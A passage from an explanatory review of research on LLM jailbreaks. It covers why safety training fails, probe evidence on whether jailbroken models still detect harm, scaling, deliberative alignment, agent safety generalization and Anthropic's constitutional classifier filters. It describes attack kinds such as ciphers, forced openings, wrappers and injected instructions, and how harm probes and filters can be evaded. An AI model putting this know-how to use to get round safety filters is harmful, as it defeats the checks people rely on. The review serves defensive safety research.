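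Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and *a* rises with the number of harmful replies. The quantity 1 − Φ(*a*<sub>ε</sub>) is an upper bound on the share of the space of possible outputs that the attacker cannot reach. It shrinks as the attacker gets stronger or as harmful replies outnumber safe ones. The factor *γ*<sub>s</sub> measures how much training concentrates models in that safe region, compared with a uniform distribution.

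The guarantee depends on *γ*<sub>s</sub>. Suppose only a thousandth of the space is out of the attacker's reach. The attacker then succeeds with a probability of at least 99% if *γ*<sub>s</sub> is 10, but if it is 1,000, the bound is zero and there is no guarantee. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the result holds only if training does not concentrate models in an extremely safe area, and the theorem cannot show whether real training does so.

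Their practical proposal concerns the KL penalty in RLHF, which Wei and colleagues also blamed. Su and colleagues object that the supervised version used as the reference still gives some probability to harmful answers. They leave the penalty unchanged for harmless prompts. For a harmful prompt *x*, they compare the model with what the supervised version would write for a safer prompt *x*<sub>s</sub>, such as the same request preceded by a reminder about ethical standards. In the notation used earlier for InstructGPT, training then maximises

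$$E\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{SFT}(\cdot \mid x_s)\big)$$

They tested a DPO-based version of this change against ten attack methods and unmodified requests. The average attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and from 28.4% to 20.9% on 100 requests from another set, AdvBench. A helpfulness score fell from 6.9 to 6.7 out of 10. When they applied the safer wording to harmless prompts too, the model became less safe, so the gain did not come just from adding the reminder everywhere.

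These results support Wei and colleagues' claim that the penalty works against safety, but suggest that the penalty is a minor part of the problem. On HarmBench, changing it lowered the average attack success rate by only about an eighth, and one of the automated attacks still worked 47.5% of the time.

### Does a jailbroken model still register harm?

When a jailbreak works through competing objectives, the model's activations should still distinguish the request from harmless ones, but other goals outweigh the push to refuse. When it works through mismatched generalization, the request's unfamiliar form may keep the model from detecting the harm at all. Wei and colleagues do not draw this contrast. It is a loose inference from their definitions, since a model could also detect harm in an unfamiliar input without having learned to refuse it.

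The clearest evidence that the signal can survive comes from forced openings. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to score requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). On a small Qwen2.5 model, a forced opening cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The harmful requests the model now answered scored 0.975 on average, compared with 0.966 for harmful requests it refused when asked plainly and 0.055 for harmless ones.

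We would expect this result from competing objectives, but two details weaken the evidence. Text in the reply cannot change activations the model has already computed for the request, so some of the result may follow from the model's architecture. The probe also responds partly to alarming words, and it was much worse at separating harmful from harmless requests on a test that included harmless questions with such words.

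Other work suggests that recognising harm and refusing are separate processes. According to *SpecCloak* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal without reversing the model's internal judgement of harm, and Chowdhury and colleagues found that role play weakens the link between that judgement and refusal. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), researchers disabled the parts of a model that normally produce refusals, and the model did not refuse even when they amplified its internal signal of harm up to twentyfold. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions in activation space for harm and for refusal diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and suggests that some jailbreaks exploit this divergence.

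Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, found the same separation in what models wrote. They studied open models whose weights they had altered so that the models would comply with harmful requests. Some of these models still rated the requests as serious violations, about as strongly as the original models did. Others complied just as readily but had largely lost the ability to make that judgement. Compliance alone therefore does not show whether a model has detected the harm. However, a jailbreak prompt does not change the weights, so it may work differently.

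Several studies trace the conflict to attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) identifies some heads that promote continuing the text and others that promote safety, which closely matches competing objectives. *DETAM* (2025) tested the same jailbreaks with an instruction to be helpful and with an instruction to be safe. The heads most sensitive to jailbreaks gave much less attention to the harmful request under the helpful instruction. This also fits a conflict between goals, but a model that attends less to the harmful words may also register them less strongly. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) finds that safety in Llama 2 depends heavily on a few heads, which have less influence under jailbreak prompts.

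Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) got results that point the other way in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. They trained a classifier that uses the attention patterns in Llama 3.1 8B to score how harmful a request is. They then tested 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each with and without a jailbreak wrapper. Wrapping raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from 5% to 27% and lowered the harm scores of those requests.

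The successful attacks also tended to score as less harmful than the failed ones. Luo and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.220, which means that a randomly chosen successful attack scored higher than a randomly chosen failed one about 22% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A filter based on the score, set to block about 5% of harmless requests, stopped 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones.

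The finding held up in several checks. Four other ways of reading the model's internal signals gave AUROCs between 0.145 and 0.248. A second automated judge accepted only 14 of the 27 successes, but the AUROC remained 0.220. The pattern was stronger in Qwen. In Mistral the result was close to chance, though Mistral already answered 68% of the harmful requests without a wrapper. Seven stronger attacks on Llama gave some results near chance and none clearly above it. The main result is based on 27 successes, and no person checked the labels.

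Wrapping hides the harm only partly. The classifier still separated wrapped harmful requests from wrapped harmless ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.803, down from 0.936 for plain requests. The few plain harmful requests that Llama answered also had lower scores than those it refused, so part of the pattern may arise because some requests are milder than others. But the scores of wrapped requests still predicted success after Luo and colleagues took the plain scores into account. They hypothesize that wrapping weakens the signs of harm and separately changes whatever governs compliance.

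Some of the disagreement between studies probably arises because researchers examine different layers of a model. Zhang and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts resemble plainly harmful requests in early layers but come to resemble harmless ones in later layers. A study of early layers could therefore find the signal of harmfulness intact while a study of later layers found it fading. Jain and colleagues' clusters, however, were clearest in the later layers. In their artificial language, "unsafe" meant only that the model had been trained to refuse the input, so they could not distinguish a failure to recognise harm from a failure to refuse.

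The type of attack also matters, because an encoding disguises the request while a forced opening leaves it readable. When Luo and colleagues put harmful and harmless requests into Base64, their classifier could no longer tell them apart (AUROC 0.51), and two simple ciphers had the same effect. Mismatched generalization would predict this result, but there are simpler explanations. The classifier was trained on plain text, and a model with 8 billion parameters may be unable to read much Base64, as GPT-3.5 Turbo was in the original tests.

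## Whether scale, new training methods or filters solve the problem

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not stop jailbreaks. As part of that argument, they thought GPT-5 might reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, though GPT-4 could not. In their tests, GPT-4 gave unclear replies to 62% of the harmful requests in ROT13, refused 22% and answered 16%. A model that read the cipher fluently would answer or refuse the requests that got unclear replies, depending on whether its safety training covered them.

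By the end of 2024, OpenAI had a model, o1, that could read ROT13. o1 works through a problem in writing before it replies, and OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) reproduces its reasoning in one example. A user who wanted to evade the police asked in ROT13 about untraceable payments for an adult website, and added instructions meant to make the model comply. o1 decoded the message, recognised the trick, went through OpenAI's rules and refused.

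The ability arrived roughly as predicted, but it also helped the model to refuse, because the request was no longer unfamiliar once o1 had written it out in plain English. Wei and colleagues treated new abilities mainly as openings for attackers and did not discuss how they could help defenders in this way. However, OpenAI chose the example, and one refusal does not show how often o1 refused. Zhu and colleagues' tests on Claude suggested that the same skill also makes a successful jailbreak more useful.

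### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested how model size affects robustness in two families of open models: Pythia, with 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tasks were classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam, which made success easy to judge and let the team include very small models. The attacks added a short string of text to each input. The team counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that its ordinary mistakes would not count as successful attacks.

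Among models without safety training, larger ones resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. When Pythia models judged film reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference. Larger Qwen models consistently resisted attacks better on StrongREJECT's harmful requests, but those models had already had safety training. These results fit the claim that scale alone is not enough.

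The team then trained the classifiers on attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer examples to become robust, but more computing power. To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much computing an attacker needed for a 2% success rate as the defender spent more on training. On logarithmic scales, a straight line with slope *s* corresponds to

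$$A = cD^{s}$$

where *D* is the defender's computing, *A* is the attacker's and *c* is a constant. For every model size they studied, the slope was below 1, so a defender who doubled spending forced the attacker to spend less than twice as much. If *s* were 0.5, for instance, the defender would have to spend four times as much to double the attacker's cost. The slope describes how fast the costs grow, not which side pays more at present.

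Howe and colleagues found that the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and they think defence could eventually take less compute than attack if the trend continues. That would be a benefit of scale, but it depends on adversarial training, and they observed the trend mainly in classifiers, not in chatbots facing new kinds of jailbreak.

### Reasoning about the rules

In ordinary safety training, a model has to infer the rules from examples of good and bad replies. OpenAI thought jailbreaks worked partly for this reason and partly because models had to answer immediately. Its "deliberative alignment" method teaches the rules directly. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data. It then gave the model requests along with the relevant safety rules, collected replies whose reasoning referred to those rules, and removed the rules from the prompts. Training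 on these examples taught the model to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning with a reward model that was given the rules.

OpenAI reports that o1 refused StrongREJECT's jailbreaks while still answering harmless requests better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the results but pointed out that people had designed those jailbreaks against models that did not reason this way. New attacks aimed at the reasoning might do better.

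Another OpenAI team did try new attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer and measured how often attacks succeeded, without training the models against them. In one group of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it give a wrong answer, such as 42. In many of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Sometimes a little extra reasoning first made the attack more successful, perhaps because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

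Longer reasoning was a less reliable defense against harmful requests, and did not consistently reduce the success of an automated attacker that kept rewording questions from StrongREJECT. The attacker often found a wording for which an answer did not clearly break the rules. Some of these cases may hardly count as jailbreaks, since even people struggled to agree on whether the replies were harmful. But requests to a chatbot are usually closer to these ambiguous cases than to arithmetic with one right answer. Reasoning helps a model apply a rule to an unfamiliar case, but as Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot make up for a rule that is vague or missing.

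They contrast longer reasoning with larger-scale pretraining, which had done little to improve robustness. They also cite a 2024 analysis by Ren and colleagues, which found that models with more pretraining tended to do worse on jailbreak benchmarks. This supports Wei and colleagues' argument about scale as they meant it in 2023, when developers improved models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text.

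The benefit of reasoning still seems to depend on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data, and finds that models that are already fairly robust gain the most. If that is right, reasoning helps safety training work against more attacks but does not replace it. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning also made small open models more robust when the reasoning was hidden, but consistently made them less robust when others could see the intermediate steps.

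*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives more direct evidence that models trained to reason about rules can apply what they learn to new cases. The researchers used AI agents to write examples of reasoning about safety policies. Training on 5,000 of these examples raised the share of safe replies from 76% to 96% on requests like those in training, and from 31% to about 86% on other requests. Two open models, Mixtral and Qwen, replied safely to 94% and 95% of jailbreaks, although the training contained none. The training made Mixtral somewhat less useful.

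Wei and colleagues suggest building human values into pretraining, and a side result from Qwen is relevant to this. The model was already fairly safe on ordinary requests, which *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* attributes to its extensive pretraining. Conventional safety training made it less safe on these requests, but training on examples with reasoning did not. Pretraining may therefore leave a model with safe habits as well as unsafe ones, though this result did not test pretraining designed for safety. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base model they started from.

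Coverage of other languages is also still uneven. Yong and Kreutzer (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications on language model safety from 2020 to 2024 and found that even widely used languages other than English received very little attention. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried to help close this gap by training three small open models to copy refusals by OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, but the training made the models less safe.

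### Whether safety is harder to transfer

"Jailbroken" attributes mismatched generalization to safety training that covers too little. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a deeper reason, that safe behaviour may depend on the task in a more complicated way than behaviour that only gets the task done. The paper studies agents, which take actions instead of only answering questions.

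Their theory concerns a simple control problem. The state of a system changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Dw_t$$

Here *x* is the state, *u* is the agent's action and *w* is a disturbance. The matrix *A* describes how the current state affects the next one, and *B* and *D* describe the effects of the action and the disturbance. Each task is a matrix *Q* that sets the penalty for different states. Each task has a best controller that ignores safety, *K*<sub>unsafe</sub>(*Q*), and one that does best under the worst permitted disturbances, *K*<sub>safe</sub>(*Q*).

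Slutzky and colleagues compare how sharply the two controllers change from task to task. Their measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the controller per unit of change in the task. A function that changes more sharply is usually harder to predict from examples. They prove that, under certain conditions,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \ge \frac{\alpha^3}{\lVert A\rVert\,(2+4\lVert B\rVert^2\lVert R^{-1}\rVert)}\;\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

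where *R* sets the cost of actions and *α*, which is at most 1, measures how closely the extreme values of *A*, *B* and *R* line up.

The fraction can be arbitrarily large, but only when ‖*A*‖ is small, meaning the system settles quickly if left alone. If *B* and *R* are identity matrices and *α* is 1, the theorem applies when ‖*A*‖ is below about 0.26, but ‖*A*‖ must be below about 0.17 to guarantee that the safe controller changes more sharply. The proof alone gives limited support to a general claim about safety. In simulations, however, the safe controller consistently changed more sharply, even when the theorem's conditions did not hold.

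The team then trained agents to imitate teachers. In one experiment, a small neural network learned to fly a simulated drone to different places. One teacher ignored safety, another avoided forbidden regions, and a third coped with hostile pushes. In the other experiment, a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters learned to use software for managing customer records. Its teacher was GPT-5.2, prompted with or without safety rules. The rules included warning the user about invalid email addresses and not saving personal information without telling the user. The table shows how far the agents' actions differed from their teachers'. The scales for the two experiments are not comparable.

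| Agent | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Ignored safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Drone | Avoided forbidden regions | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Drone | Coped with disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Office agent | Ignored safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Office agent | Followed safety rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |

The office agent imitated both teachers about equally well on familiar tasks. On new tasks, its error rose by 57% with the safe teacher and by only 7% with the other. This pattern fits mismatched generalization, and it appeared without an attacker. But the error measures distance from the teacher, not harm, and a 1-billion-parameter model poorly represents the best models of 2026.

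The office agent also had to infer the safety rules from examples, the weakness OpenAI had tried to remove by teaching models the rules directly. Slutzky and colleagues suggest that agents need better ways to represent the link between a task and how to do it safely. Learning explicit rules might be one such way, but they did not test it.

### Filters and safety-capability parity

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and filter its inputs and outputs. Wei and colleagues doubted that a weaker model could filter them well, and expected the problem to grow as models learned to hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

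In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model write examples of each. To widen coverage, they translated and reworded the examples and added known types of jailbreak. One classifier, itself a language model, checks the request. Another scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it at any point, so an agreeable opening does not get the rest of the reply past the filter.

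To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on nearly all forbidden questions in the field, and offered up to $15,000. In an estimated 4,720 hours, no one found a method that answered all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused far too many requests for general use. A later version, built on the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, was tested on new automated jailbreaks instead of by these participants. It blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% without the filters. It increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

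Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested filters of this second kind against human attackers. (This is Jerry Wei, not Alexander.) In 695,000 attempts, attackers found 13 serious jailbreaks, each of which worked on more than five of eight test questions. Four got answers to all eight with at least half the normal detail, after an average of 27 hours' work. Because these filters judged the reply without seeing the request, Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with a single classifier that reads both. Attackers then found two serious jailbreaks in 226,000 attempts, less than half the earlier rate. With so few jailbreaks, a split at least this favourable to the new system would happen by chance about a quarter of the time even if both systems were equally vulnerable.

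The new classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old filters. The final version cut its cost by a factor of more than 40. A very cheap check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. The cheap check is a linear probe, which estimates the probability of harm from the guarded model's own activations:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b)$$

Here *ψ*<sub>t</sub> is the activations after *t* tokens, *W* and *b* are learned weights, and *σ* turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The second check combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight questions with a level of detail comparable to an unguarded model's.

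These results are evidence against a simple version of safety-capability parity. In the single-classifier version, a filter built on Claude 3.5 Haiku protected the much larger Claude Opus 4. This can work partly because the filter doesn't have to understand everything the guarded model can. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, so it can reject some messages without decoding them. The filters also have a narrower task, since they cover a few kinds of weapon, whereas the requests in "Jailbroken" covered many kinds of harm, some with less obvious boundaries.

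The final system, by contrast, gets some of its strength from the model it guards, because its probe is a tiny classifier that uses the larger model's internal representations of the text. This comes close to what Wei and colleagues asked for, and it takes very little extra computation. But the filter may fail when those representations don't reflect the harm, as Luo and colleagues' results on successful jailbreaks suggest can happen.

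Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the strength of any defence with several layers depends heavily on whether the layers fail in the same cases. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in only one case in ten billion. If they always failed in the same cases, the ten would be no better than one. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate classifiers seemed to pick up different signals, which is a reason to combine them. However, real safeguards are unlikely to be fully independent.

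Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme tested an intermediate version of its filters, which had two classifiers and no probes, and found no jailbreak that got the model to answer every question in nearly full detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools. The filters had made jailbreaking slow and laborious, which it had not been in the 2023 tests on GPT-4 and Claude.
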